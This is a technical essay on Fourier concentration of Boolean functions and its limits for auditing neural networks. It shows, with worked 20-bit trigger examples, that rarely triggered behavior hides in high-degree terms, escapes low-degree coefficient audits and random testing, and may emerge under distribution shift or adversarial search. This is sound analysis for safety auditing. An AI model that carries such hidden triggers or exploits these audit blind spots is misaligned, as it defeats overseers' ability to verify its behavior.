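# Average-case Fourier concentration and behavior on rare inputs

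## What Fourier concentration says about a function

Fourier analysis of Boolean functions rewrites any function of several yes/no variables as a weighted sum of products of those variables, ranging from single variables to the product of all of them. For many functions, the products of only a few variables are enough to reproduce the output very closely on average. This interests people who study neural networks, because a person or a program can check a short list of products. But the average is over a chosen distribution of inputs, so inputs that almost never occur under that distribution barely affect it, whatever the function does there.

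### The expansion

Write "yes" and "no" as −1 and 1, so that an input with n variables is a point x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of the set {−1,1}^n, which has 2^n points. For each subset S of the variables, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the variables in S. It equals 1 when an even number of them are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. The empty set gives the constant 1. Every real-valued function f on {−1,1}^n has exactly one expression of the form

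f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all 2^n subsets. This is the Fourier expansion of f, and the numbers f̂(S) are its Fourier coefficients. The degree of a term is the number of variables in S, and the degree of a function is the highest degree with a nonzero coefficient.

O'Donnell (2014) shows by interpolation that f can be written as a weighted sum of parities. For any input a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 at a and 0 at every other input. Multiplying each product by f(a) and summing over all a therefore gives f, and expanding the products leaves only parities. The coefficient f̂(S) of the parity χ_S can be computed more directly as the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. When f takes only the values −1 and 1, this average is the fraction of inputs where f agrees with the parity minus the fraction where it disagrees.

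Take the majority function on three variables, which outputs whichever sign occurs more often. It agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs (it disagrees only when x₂ and x₃ both oppose x₁), so the coefficient of x₁ is 6/8 − 2/8 = ½, and by symmetry x₂ and x₃ have the same coefficient. It agrees with x₁x₂x₃ on only two inputs, which gives −½. The constant and the three pairs get zero, because flipping all three signs flips the majority but leaves those terms unchanged. So

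Maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

| Number of −1s in the input | Inputs of this kind | Majority | x₁x₂x₃ | ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

### What it costs to drop terms

The last column of the table is the expansion without its cubic term. How much the omission costs follows from an identity about squares. Multiply two parities χ_S and χ_T: any variable in both sets appears squared and turns into 1, which leaves the parity of the variables that lie in exactly one of the sets. If S and T differ, that parity averages to zero over uniformly random inputs. If they are equal, it is the constant 1. Now write f(x)² as a double sum over S and T and take the average. All the cross terms vanish, and what remains is Parseval's identity:

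E[f(x)²] = Σ_S f̂(S)².

For a ±1-valued function the left side is 1, so the squared coefficients add up to 1. The squared coefficient f̂(S)² is the weight of f on S.

Suppose we truncate the Fourier expansion of f by dropping every term above degree d. The difference between f and the truncation is the sum of the dropped terms, called the spectral tail. Applying Parseval's identity to the tail shows that the L2 error, the average squared difference between f and the truncation, equals the total weight of the dropped terms. No other polynomial of degree at most d has a smaller error, because changing a retained coefficient adds the square of the change to the error.

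A function has ε-concentration up to degree d if its weight above degree d is at most ε. In the majority example, the cubic term carries weight ¼, so the function has ¼-concentration up to degree 1. O'Donnell shows that a decision tree with s leaves, which tests one variable at a time and branches on its value, has ε-concentration up to degree log₂(s/ε). For a thousand leaves and ε = 0.001, that degree is about 20, regardless of the number of variables. The parity of all n variables, by contrast, has all its weight at degree n, so every truncation below that degree is the zero function.

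Most questions about a classifier concern its yes/no output, and the L2 error of an approximation limits how often the approximation's sign gets that output wrong. Let f be ±1-valued, let g be any real-valued approximation with L2 error ε, and predict f(x) by the sign of g(x). Wherever the sign is wrong, f(x) and g(x) are on opposite sides of zero, so their squared difference is at least 1. The average squared difference is ε, so the sign is wrong on at most an ε fraction of inputs. The bound can be loose. For three-variable majority with g(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), it allows errors on a quarter of the inputs, but the sign of g(x) is right on all eight.

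### Learning from low-degree coefficients

The use of these facts for learning goes back to *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability* (Linial, Mansour and Nisan, 1993; conference version 1989). The paper studies circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers, and proves that a circuit with M gates in D layers has weight less than 2M·2^(−t^(1/D)/20) above degree t. In outline, the proof fixes most of the variables to random values. A theorem of Johan Håstad implies that a shallow circuit then becomes, with very high probability, a function of low degree. If the original circuit had large weight on high-degree terms, the simplified function would, on average, have high-degree weight too, so the original circuit cannot have much.

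The learning algorithm needs only random inputs with their correct outputs. Each coefficient is an average, so the learner estimates it by averaging f(x)χ_S(x) over the sample. It does this for every S up to the chosen degree, adds up the estimated terms, and predicts the sign of the sum. By Parseval's identity, the squared L2 error of the sum is the total squared error in the estimated coefficients plus the tail. More data shrinks the first part but not the tail, because the learner doesn't estimate coefficients above the chosen degree.

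There are about n^k Fourier coefficients up to degree k, and for these circuits k needs to grow only like a power of log n. The running time is therefore more than polynomial but far below 2^n. Linial and colleagues state explicitly that the method learns circuits only when the inputs are uniformly random.

### Everything depends on the reference distribution

That restriction applies beyond one algorithm because the averages that define coefficients, weights and L2 error are all taken over a reference distribution, which so far has been uniform. In *Improved Learning of AC0 Functions* (1991), Furst, Jackson and Smith extended the analysis to variables that are independent but not balanced. They replaced each xᵢ with zᵢ, obtained by subtracting the mean of xᵢ and dividing by its standard deviation. Products of the zᵢ then replace the parities, and Parseval's identity holds with averages over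 the new distribution.

The weights, however, move. Take the function x₁x₂, which under uniform inputs has all its weight at degree 2, and suppose each variable now equals 1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 0.8 and its standard deviation 0.6, so xᵢ = 0.8 + 0.6zᵢ and

x₁x₂ = 0.64 + 0.48z₁ + 0.48z₂ + 0.36z₁z₂.

The squared coefficients put 41% of the weight on the constant, 46% at degree 1 and only 13% at degree 2. The function is the same, but both variables are usually 1, so their product is usually 1 and a constant guess does well.

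Furst and colleagues showed that the shallow circuits keep their concentration under such distributions, although the bound on their algorithm's running time grows exponentially as the variables become more lopsided. Correlated variables are a worse problem. If x₃ equals x₁x₂ on every input the distribution produces, no average over that distribution can distinguish the two-variable term x₁x₂ from the one-variable term x₃, so whether the behavior has degree 1 or 2 is a matter of convention. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *From Approximation to Emergence* that concentration is always relative to a distribution, and that a different distribution can change which features count as low-degree.

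### The average input and the worst input

Even with the distribution fixed, the L2 error does not determine how the error is spread over the inputs. The pointwise error of an approximation is its largest difference from f at any single input. Dropping the cubic term from three-variable majority gives a difference of ½ at every input, so the L2 error is ¼ and the pointwise error is ½. An L2 error of ¼ could also come from a difference of 2 on one input in sixteen and none on the rest.

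A small pointwise error implies a small L2 error, because the average squared error cannot exceed the maximum. However, each input has probability 2^(−n) under the uniform distribution, so an L2 error of ε guarantees only that the squared pointwise error is at most 2^n·ε. With 100 variables, 2^n is about 1.27 × 10^30, so this bound is useless for any ε one could hope to measure. For example, two ±1-valued functions that disagree at exactly one input have an L2 error of 4/2^n, but their pointwise error is 2, the largest possible.

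### Why an auditor would want a short list

For a neural network, the variables could be features, meaning properties of the input or patterns in the network's internal activity that are either present or absent. With n features there are 2^n combinations, too many to inspect. If the behavior were a function of degree d in those features, describing it fully would take only about n^d terms. With 100 features and degree 3, there would be 166,751 terms, which an auditor could rank by weight and read.

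The saving shrinks quickly as n grows, and large models have many features. A million features form about 500 billion pairs. But a list can also be short because few coefficients are large. The squared coefficients of a ±1-valued function add up to 1, so at most 1/τ² coefficients can have magnitude τ or more. O'Donnell describes an algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin that lists all of these, whatever their degree, and omits coefficients well below τ. It runs in time polynomial in n and 1/τ, provided it can query the function on inputs of its choice.

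Mixon and Peterson (2015) suggested in *Learning Boolean functions with concentrated spectra*, by analogy with shallow circuits, that the real-world functions deep networks learn well might have highly concentrated Fourier expansions. They tested the idea on images of handwritten zeros and ones, each shrunk to a 5 × 5 grid of black and white cells. A classifier that used 150 of the 2,626 parities of degree at most 3 in these 25 variables misread 28 of 3,800 test images, or 0.74%.

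That result is good for so short a formula, but it applies only to the images in the database. The grid allows about 33.5 million patterns, and the database contains 12,665 images of zeros and ones, so the images cover at most 0.04% of the patterns. The test doesn't measure how the classifier behaves on the rest. Mixon and Peterson also did not examine a neural network's own expansion, which would have to be measured separately. Zhao cautions that even when concentration holds, it shows only that a good low-degree polynomial exists, not whether a network computes its answers in a similar way.

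Researchers hope to use such lists for more than accurate prediction. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, describes the long-term aims of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what the parts of a neural network compute. For safety, Olah wanted to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". He observed that machine learning normally deals in expected values over a distribution, while the safety worry is about unfamiliar inputs and worst-case behavior. He suggested that if researchers had a complete set of a model's features, they might be able to go through them one by one and so cover "all model behavior" in some sense. This would be difficult because networks represent more features than they have neurons, and because the methods would have to work on very large models. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

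A catalog of features leaves open what the features do in combination. A list of low-degree interactions is one precise way to fill that gap, though he was not thinking of Fourier terms. Proponents later acknowledged the same gap in their own work. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, reported features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed relevant to safety. It cautioned that none had been shown to be useful for safety, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits in which the features take part. The ambition had narrowed by November 2026, at least in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which recommends interpretability as one layer of defense among several and not as a guarantee on its own.

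A low-degree list falls short of Olah's aim because he wanted a claim about every input, and concentration is an average over a distribution of inputs. Better tools for finding features would not change this. Suppose an auditor has a hundred features, a complete list of the interactions up to degree d, and a proof that the weight above d is at most 0.001. The auditor reads every term and finds nothing wrong. Under the uniform distribution, the sign-rounding bound still allows the model and the list to give opposite answers on up to about 1.27 × 10^27 inputs. The bound does not restrict which inputs these are, so they could be scattered with no pattern, or they could be exactly the inputs that contain some trigger phrase.

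## How a rare trigger disappears from the low-degree terms

A trigger is a condition that inputs rarely meet and that changes a model's behavior when they do. For example, let f(x) = −1 when 20 chosen input bits all equal 1, and f(x) = 1 otherwise. The input may contain any number of other bits, which f ignores. An output of 1 represents acceptable behavior, and −1 represents behavior an auditor would want to know about. Under the uniform distribution, the trigger has probability 2^(−20), slightly less than one in a million.

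### The coefficients of the trigger

Call the 20 bits x₁, …, x₂₀. The product of the factors (1 + xᵢ)/2 equals 1 at the trigger and 0 everywhere else, so

f(x) = 1 − 2 · (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 ⋯ (1 + x₂₀)/2.

Multiplying out the product gives one parity for each subset of the 20 bits, each with coefficient 2^(−20). The constant term of f is therefore 1 − 2^(−19). Every nonempty subset S of the 20 bits has f̂(S) = −2^(−19), about −0.0000019, and any parity that involves a bit outside these 20 has coefficient zero.

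So the trigger makes the same tiny contribution to more than a million terms, most of which have high degree. Of the 1,048,576 subsets of 20 bits, only 21,700 have five members or fewer. The other 1,026,876 each have weight 2^(−38), so the total weight above degree 5 is about 3.7 × 10^(−6). The degree-5 truncation is therefore an excellent approximation by the standard of spectral concentration.

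At the trigger, every parity of the 20 bits equals 1, so the truncation equals the sum of the coefficients it keeps, which is 1 − 2 × 21,700/2^20, or about +0.96. The correct value is −1, and this single input pattern accounts for 98% of the L2 error. On all other patterns the retained parities nearly cancel, and the truncation stays between 0.97 and 1.03. It is therefore positive at every input, so an auditor who rounds it to ±1 gets the constant function +1.

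| Highest degree kept | Nonzero terms kept | Weight dropped (millionths) | Value at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.81 | +0.999998 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 3.74 | +0.959 |
| 9 | 431,910 | 2.24 | +0.176 |
| 10 | 616,666 | 1.57 | −0.176 |
| 15 | 1,042,380 | 0.02 | −0.988 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0 | −1 |

The truncated expansion first has the correct sign at the trigger at degree 10, when it includes more than 600,000 terms. The L2 error can't be used to detect the wrong sign at lower degrees, since it is already below four in a million when only the constant term is kept. The same holds for any rare behavior, because a function that equals −1 with probability α and 1 otherwise has L2 error 4α from the constant 1. In such cases, an auditor can learn little from a small tail beyond the fact that the behavior is rare.

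Random testing is not reliable here either. The probability that a million independent uniform inputs all miss the trigger is (1 − 2^(−20))^1,000,000, or about 39%. (If the inputs came from a distribution in which the 20 bits tend to equal 1 together, the trigger could be common and easy to find.)

A low-degree polynomial can still get the trigger right. The degree-1 polynomial 19 − (x₁ + … + x₂₀) equals −1 at the trigger and is at least 1 everywhere else, so its sign agrees with f at every input. But it approximates the values of f poorly, with an average squared error of about 344. The truncation minimizes average squared error, and the trigger has a weight of less than one millionth in that average.

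A degree-5 polynomial can also equal −1 at the trigger while staying fairly close to f on average. The way to do this with the least error is to subtract a suitable multiple of the sum of all 21,700 retained parities, which raises the L2 error to about 0.00018, 48 times the minimum. However, the new polynomial is also slightly negative on the 20 patterns in which exactly one bit is −1, where f equals 1. A polynomial of such low degree cannot drop sharply at one pattern without also dropping at its neighbors. For the same reason, trapping f between two low-degree polynomials at every input is much harder than approximating it on average.

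### A bound for any rare set

A trigger need not be a conjunction of bits. Let A be any set of inputs with probability α under the uniform distribution, and let its indicator 1_A equal 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. By Parseval's identity, the total weight of the indicator is α. The level-k inequality limits how much of this weight can lie at or below degree k. In the form that O'Donnell proves, it reads

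weight of 1_A up to degree k ≤ α² · ((2e/k) · ln(1/α))^k,

for every whole number k from 1 up to 2 ln(1/α), where ln is the natural logarithm and e ≈ 2.718. The constant term alone contributes α², because its coefficient is the probability of A. The remaining factor limits what the other low-degree terms can add. The number of variables does not appear, so adding more input bits cannot weaken the bound.

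For an event of probability 10^(−9) and k = 5, the expression inside the outer brackets is about 22.5, and its fifth power is about 5.8 million. The weight up to degree 5 is then at most 5.8 × 10^(−12), which is under 0.6% of the total weight of 10^(−9). At least 99.4% of the weight therefore lies above degree 5, whatever rule defines the event.

For an event of probability 10^(−6), the same calculation gives a weak upper bound: 76% of the weight at degree 5 or below. The actual share can be far smaller. *A new exponential separation between quantum and classical one-way communication complexity* (2010) gives the exact weight at degree k for a trigger that fixes m bits, which is 2^(−2m) times the number of ways to choose k bits from m. For the 20-bit trigger, 2.1% of the weight is at degree 5 or below, while the upper bound from the level-k inequality is 74%.

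Other triggers come closer to the bound. A halfspace is a function that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, so a rare halfspace can describe a trigger that requires unusually many weak signals to agree. Keller and Klein (2019), in *Biased Halfspaces, Noise Sensitivity, and Local Chernoff Inequalities*, prove that for rare halfspaces in which no single bit often decides the outcome, the weight at degree k matches the level-k bound up to a factor that depends only on k. Their proof requires the event to be rarer than 2^(−999k), a condition they suspect is unnecessary, so it confirms how the bound scales but not its numerical value at realistic probabilities. When the halfspace sums very many equally weighted bits, the weight can be calculated directly because the sum behaves like a Gaussian variable. At probability 10^(−6), such a trigger has only about 4% of its weight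 up to degree 5, which is twice the conjunction's share.

At degree 1, the bound is much closer to tight. O'Donnell's sharper version limits the degree-1 weight to 2α² ln(1/α), and the Gaussian example reaches 89% of that limit at probability α = 10^(−6). *On Average Distance, Level-1 Fourier Weight, and Chang's Lemma* (2025) improves the degree-1 bound for sets of probability below ¼, but the example shows that no improvement can lower the limit by more than about 11% at α = 10^(−6).

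### Why low-degree terms cannot follow a rare event

The proof uses a noisy copy y of the input x, made by keeping each bit with probability ρ and otherwise replacing it with a fresh random bit. The noise operator T_ρ averages a function g over these copies, so T_ρ g(x) = E[g(y)]. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that T_ρ multiplies every term of degree j by ρ^j, so high-degree terms shrink the most. The factor is ρ^j because a parity of j bits averages to zero if any of them is replaced, and the noise keeps all j with probability ρ^j.

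Averaging also flattens peaks, and hypercontractivity says by how much. For a number p of at least 1, define the size ‖g‖_p as the average of |g(x)|^p, raised to the power 1/p. A larger p gives peaks more influence on the result. The operator T_ρ is hypercontractive, meaning that its output is no larger than its input even when one measures the output with a larger p:

‖T_ρ g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖_p, where p = 1 + ρ².

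This inequality gives a strong bound for the indicator of a rare set A, which is zero except on a small fraction α of inputs. Its norm ‖1_A‖_p is α^(1/p), which for small α and p below 2 is much smaller than ‖1_A‖₂ = √α.

Now let x be uniformly random and y its noisy copy. The probability that both lie in A is the average of 1_A(x) · T_ρ 1_A(x). In Fourier terms, this is the sum of ρ^|S| times the squared coefficient of 1_A on S, which also equals the square of ‖T_√ρ 1_A‖₂. Applying the hypercontractive inequality to T_√ρ gives

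Pr[x and y both in A] ≤ α^(2/(1+ρ)).

Noise tends to move a point out of a small set. *Hypercontractivity Continued* (Bun, 2022) works out the case ρ = 1/3, where each bit flips with probability 1/3, and shows that a random point of A ends up outside A with probability at least 1 − √α. For the 20-bit trigger, a point stays inside only if none of the 20 bits flips, which has probability (2/3)^20, or about 0.0003. The upper bound on this probability, √α, is about 0.001.

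The rest is short. Each term of degree at most k enters the Fourier sum with a factor of at least ρ^k. If W is the weight of 1_A up to degree k, then

ρ^k · W ≤ α^(2/(1+ρ)) ≤ α^(2(1−ρ)).

The best choice is ρ = k/(2 ln(1/α)). Because ρ must not exceed 1, the inequality requires k ≤ 2 ln(1/α). With this choice, 1/ρ^k becomes (2 ln(1/α)/k)^k and α^(−2ρ) becomes e^k. The product of these two factors and α² is the bound in the level-k inequality.

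*Hypercontractivity on the symmetric group* (Filmus, Kindler and colleagues, 2020) sketches another proof that works directly with low-degree polynomials. If g has degree at most k, then ‖g‖_q ≤ (q − 1)^(k/2) · ‖g‖₂ for every q ≥ 2, so g cannot be small on most inputs and very large on a few. An indicator that is nonzero on very few inputs therefore overlaps only slightly with its own low-degree part.

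Both proofs assume independent, balanced bits. *Detecting Low-Degree Truncation* (De, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for other independent variables, with a constant that depends on their distribution. That constant can be large, and Filmus and colleagues warn that the ordinary inequality becomes very weak when each bit almost always has the same value. This is because a rare event can then have a low-degree indicator. If x₁ equals −1 on only one input in a million, that event is about as rare as the 20-bit trigger, but its indicator (1 − x₁)/2 has degree 1. An auditor whose variables include such a rare feature could read the event directly from the list.

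### Comparing coefficients finds less than looking for the event

Suppose an auditor compares a model f with a trusted model g. Both output ±1, and they disagree only on a set A of probability α. For any S, f̂(S) − ĝ(S) is the average of (f(x) − g(x))χ_S(x), which is zero outside A and ±2 inside it, so no coefficient differs by more than 2α. The 20-bit trigger reaches this limit, since each of its 1,048,576 coefficients differs from that of the constant function 1 by exactly 2^(−19).

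The level-k inequality limits how much the many small differences can add up to. De and colleagues note that it also holds for functions with values between −1 and 1, with the average absolute value in place of α. Applying it to (f − g)/2 shows that the weight of f − g up to degree k is at most four times the bound for 1_A. If we measure distance as the square root of the L2 error, then with α = 10^(−9) and k = 5, the low-degree parts of the two models are at most 4.8 × 10^(−6) apart, while the full models are 6.3 × 10^(−5) apart.

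Eldan and Moshkovitz (2021), in *Reduction From Non-Unique Games To Boolean Unique Games*, use the same effect for functions of Gaussian variables. If two ±1-valued functions agree with probability 1 − δ, a simple estimate shows that their low-degree parts are within about √δ of each other. Hypercontractivity improves this to about δ, up to logarithmic factors that still come to several thousand at degree 5 and δ = 10^(−9). They needed the tighter bound for a proof in complexity theory. For an auditor, this closeness is a problem, because as the disagreement between two models becomes rarer, their low-degree parts approach each other faster than the models do.

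Sampling error makes the trigger even harder to detect from the coefficients. An estimate of a small nonconstant coefficient from m random inputs has a typical error of about 1/√m. To resolve a difference of 2α, the auditor needs about 1/(4α²) inputs, which for the 20-bit trigger is 2^38, or 275 billion. An auditor who instead watches for the output −1 has a 95% chance of seeing it within 3.1 million random inputs. The constant coefficient takes fewer inputs to estimate than the others, but only because estimating it amounts to counting how often the model outputs −1.

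Running both models on the same inputs removes most of the sampling noise from the comparison, but it doesn't help the auditor find rarer events. The estimated coefficients differ only if some sampled input lies in A, and then the auditor already has an input on which the models disagree. With m random inputs, the chance that at least one lies in A is at most mα. If none does, the two models produce identical data, and no calculation on that data can distinguish them.

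De and colleagues study a harder task, in which the tester sees only inputs, not outputs, and must decide whether part of a known distribution has been removed. The test averages every parity up to degree d, since under the full uniform distribution all the nonconstant averages would be zero. If a polynomial of degree d determines which inputs remain, and the removed part has probability at least ε, the test needs on the order of n^(d/2)/ε² samples, provided that the remaining part is not extremely small. When about half of the inputs are removed, they prove that every test needs at least on the order of n^(d/2) samples, so low-degree averages are a good way to detect an omission of that size. For an omission of one part in a million, the factor 1/ε² alone is 10^12, although their lower bound doesn't show that a better test would need that many samples.

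All of this concerns estimated coefficients, and exact ones can contain much more information. Keller and Klein cite a 1961 theorem by Chow that the coefficients of degree 0 and 1 determine a halfspace completely. The 20-bit trigger is a halfspace, because f(x) is the sign of ℓ(x) = 19 − (x₁ + … + x₂₀). Suppose another ±1-valued function g had the same coefficients up to degree 1. The average of (f − g)ℓ would then be zero, since ℓ contains only terms of those degrees. But wherever f and g differ, (f − g)ℓ equals 2|ℓ|, which is at least 2, so they cannot differ anywhere. The exact coefficients of degree 0 and 1 therefore identify the trigger, but each differs from the corresponding coefficient of the constant function 1 by only about 0.000002.

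Most functions are not determined by their low-degree coefficients, even when those are known exactly. *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions* (2026) considers a uniformly random ±1-valued function of p bits and any fixed c below ½. With probability approaching 1 as p grows, a different ±1-valued function has exactly the same coefficients up to degree cp. The proof is a counting argument. Each coefficient can take at most 2^p + 1 values, and there are too few coefficients up to that degree to give each of the 2^(2^p) functions its own list.

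We can build two such functions that disagree only rarely, which the theorem itself does not guarantee. Both functions output 1 unless the 20 trigger bits all equal 1. When those bits all equal 1, one function outputs the product of six further bits, x₂₁ ⋯ x₂₆, and the other outputs the negative of that product, so the two give opposite answers on every triggered input. Every term of their difference contains all six further bits and so has degree at least 6, which means the two functions have exactly the same coefficients up to degree 5. An auditor who knew those coefficients perfectly could not tell from them which of the two behaviors the model has.

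### Exact low degree rules out rare events

If a nonconstant ±1-valued function has no Fourier terms above degree d, it takes each of its two values on at least a 2^(−d) fraction of uniform inputs. This bound can fail when the function has even a small tail above degree d.

To prove this, let h be any nonzero polynomial of degree d on {−1,1}^n, and choose a term of degree d with a nonzero coefficient. Fixing all the variables outside that term leaves a function of d variables. The coefficient of the product of all d is unchanged, because any other term that contributed to it would have to contain those d variables and at least one more, so its degree would exceed d. The remaining function is therefore not identically zero, and it is nonzero on at least one of its 2^d inputs. This holds for every setting of the other variables, so h is nonzero on at least a 2^(−d) fraction of all inputs. The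 same argument applies to 1 − f, which is nonzero exactly where f = −1, and to 1 + f, which is nonzero exactly where f = 1.

At exact degree 5, any behavior that occurs at all occurs on at least 1/32 of inputs. If an auditor knew that a model's yes/no output had exact degree 5 in balanced, independent features, 300 random tests would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of missing an existing bad behavior. The 20-bit trigger has exact degree 20, the lowest degree that an event of its rarity allows. Adding such a trigger to a function of exact degree 5 changes the output on at most a 2^(−20) fraction of inputs, which is fewer than one in a million. If it changes the output at all, the difference between the old and new functions must have degree at least 20, so the new function must too.

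An auditor can't confirm exact degree by sampling, since a million random inputs would often fail to distinguish the function with the trigger from the one without it. The theorem applies only to the final output, not to a score that the model later rounds. For example, the score 19 − (x₁ + … + x₂₀) has degree 1, but its sign is the trigger function. The figure 2^(−d) also changes when the variables are unbalanced. If the less common value of each independent variable has probability r, the same proof gives r^d. If each feature is active on one input in a thousand, an output of exact degree 2 can still contain an event as rare as one in a million.

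### When L2 error does settle every input

If a real-valued polynomial g approximates a ±1-valued function f on n bits with L2 error below 2^(−n), then rounding g gives the correct answer at every input. This is because the squared error at any input is at most 2^n times the L2 error, and therefore below 1. The threshold is sharp because if g equals f everywhere except at one input, where g is 0, then the L2 error is exactly 2^(−n) and the sign of g at that input is undefined.

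When the trigger's 20 bits are the entire input, the threshold is about 9.5 × 10^(−7). The degree-5 truncation's error is about four times that. The truncation first meets the threshold at degree 12, although rounding is already correct on every input from degree 10. If the input has 100 bits, the threshold falls to about 7.9 × 10^(−31). Dropping only the single degree-20 term leaves an error of 3.6 × 10^(−12), which is far above the threshold, so no truncation that drops any term can meet it. The 80 extra bits have no effect on f, but the auditor would have to prove this before using the 20-bit threshold.

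In practice, random sampling cannot establish that the error is this small. A ±1-valued approximation exceeds the threshold if it is wrong on even one input, and uniform sampling takes about 2^n tests on average to find that input.

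## What a small average error implies when the inputs change

An auditor who cannot get the L2 error below 2^(−n) can still limit the fraction of inputs on which the model's output is unacceptable. Suppose an approximation to a ±1-valued model has L2 error ε, and the auditor has checked that the approximation's sign is acceptable at every input. By the sign-rounding bound, the model's output is then unacceptable on at most an ε fraction of inputs. Whether this bound is enough depends on the safety claim.

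| Claim | What an L2 error of ε proves |
|---|---|
| The model rarely misbehaves on inputs from the reference distribution | Proved: at most an ε fraction |
| It rarely misbehaves on inputs from a similar distribution | Proved, with a larger fraction |
| The expected harm per use is small | Proved only if a single failure can do limited harm |
| No input makes it misbehave | Not proved, unless ε is below 2^(−n) |

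*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use inside a company. It separately defends the claims that training brings the agent's error rate down to a small number, that the rate stays below a slightly larger number ε during deployment, and that errors at rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. An L2 bound supports a claim of the first kind. The other two require facts about future inputs and the consequences of errors, although people often argue as if one claim settled the others.

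### Carrying a rare event to a new distribution

Let P be the reference distribution and Q the distribution the model meets in use. Let A be the set of inputs on which it misbehaves, with probability α under P. The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is the factor by which input x has become more common. If the ratio is never more than B, then adding up Q(x) over the inputs in A gives

Q(A) ≤ B·α.

Suppose a hospital supplied 1% of the reference data and the model is now used only there. No input has become more than 100 times as common, so a failure rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000. *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) states the same bound for squared error. If no input is more than B times as common under the new distribution Q as under the reference distribution P, the average squared error under Q is at most B times that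 under P.

A single input with a huge ratio can make B useless, even if that input hardly ever occurs. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence avoids this by averaging over inputs:

χ²(Q,P) = E_P[(Q(x)/P(x) − 1)²],

where E_P is the average under P. It is zero when the distributions are the same. Because the density ratio averages to 1 under P, expanding the square shows that the average of (Q(x)/P(x))² is 1 + χ²(Q,P). Now write Q(A) as the average under P of the density ratio times the indicator of A. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The indicator's mean square is α, so

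Q(A) ≤ √((1 + χ²(Q,P))·α).

Because of the square root, the bound is one in a thousand when α is one in a million, even if nothing has changed and χ² is zero. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to Q(x)/P(x) − 1 instead gives Q(A) ≤ α + √(χ²(Q,P)·α), which is better for small shifts and about the same for large ones.

If each bit of the 20-bit trigger now equals 1 with probability 0.9, still independently, the trigger's probability becomes 0.9^20, or about 12%. Behavior that the auditor expected once in a million inputs now occurs about once in eight.

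Both bounds allow for this. The density ratio is largest at the trigger, where it equals (0.9/0.5)^20, or about 127,000, so the first bound gives exactly the true 12%. For the second bound, 1 + χ² is a product of one factor per bit because the bits are independent. Each factor is (0.9² + 0.1²)/0.5 = 1.64, so the product over 20 bits is about 19,800 and the bound is about 14%.

### Many small shifts

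The factors also multiply when each bit shifts only slightly. Moving a bit's probability of being 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies 1 + χ² by (0.6² + 0.4²)/0.5 = 1.04 and the largest density ratio by 1.2. For an event that had probability one in a million before the shift, the two bounds grow as follows.

| Number of bits that shift | Bound from the density ratio | Bound from χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.0015 |
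| 50 | 0.009 | 0.0027 |
| 100 | above 1 | 0.007 |
| 300 | above 1 | 0.36 |
| 400 | above 1 | above 1 |

A bound above 1 is uninformative. The density-ratio bound first exceeds 1 at 76 bits, and the χ² bound does so at 353 bits. At 1,000 bits, 1 + χ² is about 10^17.

A cleverer proof would not tighten the bounds, because some rare events do become common after the shift. Under uniform inputs, the probability that at least 576 of 1,000 bits equal 1 is a little below one in a million. After the shift, it is about 94%. Other events stay rare. The probability of the 20-bit trigger rises only to 0.6^20, about one in 27,000, and a trigger on bits that did not shift keeps its original probability. An auditor who knew which bits the trigger used could apply the bounds to those bits alone, but that auditor would already have found the trigger.

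If Q includes inputs that P never produces, the density ratio is infinite and neither bound applies. Kalavasis and colleagues list ordinary ways for this to happen, such as cutting off data at a threshold. They also show that a small average squared difference between two functions under P can still limit the difference under Q, even when P misses part of the region that Q covers. Both functions must be polynomials of degree d on ordinary n-dimensional space, and Q must be log-concave, a class that includes Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex regions. The average squared difference under Q is then at most C·M^(2d) times the one under P, where C is a constant that depends on d and M is the largest value of the inverse ratio P(x)/Q(x). In a small demonstration, they fitted a product of two sine waves on a rectangle. A degree-20 polynomial stayed accurate over a sizable area outside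 the rectangle, but a six-layer neural network did not.

On yes/no inputs the result needs a further condition. The polynomial x₁ + 1 is zero whenever x₁ = −1, so it matches the zero function on that half of the inputs but differs from it on the other half. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that transfer from part of {−1,1}^n to the whole works if no single variable has much influence on the difference between the two functions. Their theorem also requires the difference to have low degree, so it doesn't cover the auditor's short list, which differs from the model by the high-degree spectral tail.

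The passage of time alone can cause an extreme shift in inputs. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes from its inputs that the year is 2032. It would almost never conclude this from today's documents, but nearly always would from 2032 onward. Hilton regards such shifts as the main reason to care about failure probabilities too small to estimate by sampling. Noticing a shift before it does damage is a separate problem, and here users would have to know that the date mattered.

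### Search as a change of distribution

A search for bad behavior also changes the input distribution. Someone who draws k random inputs and submits the most promising one can submit a member of A only if at least one of the k lies in A, which has probability at most kα. So choosing the best of k samples is a shift with B at most k, and a thousand tries raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in a thousand. An attacker who always submits a member of A has Q(A) = 1, so by the bounds above, B is at least 1/α and χ² is at least 1/α − 1. The transfer bounds therefore give no protection against this attacker.

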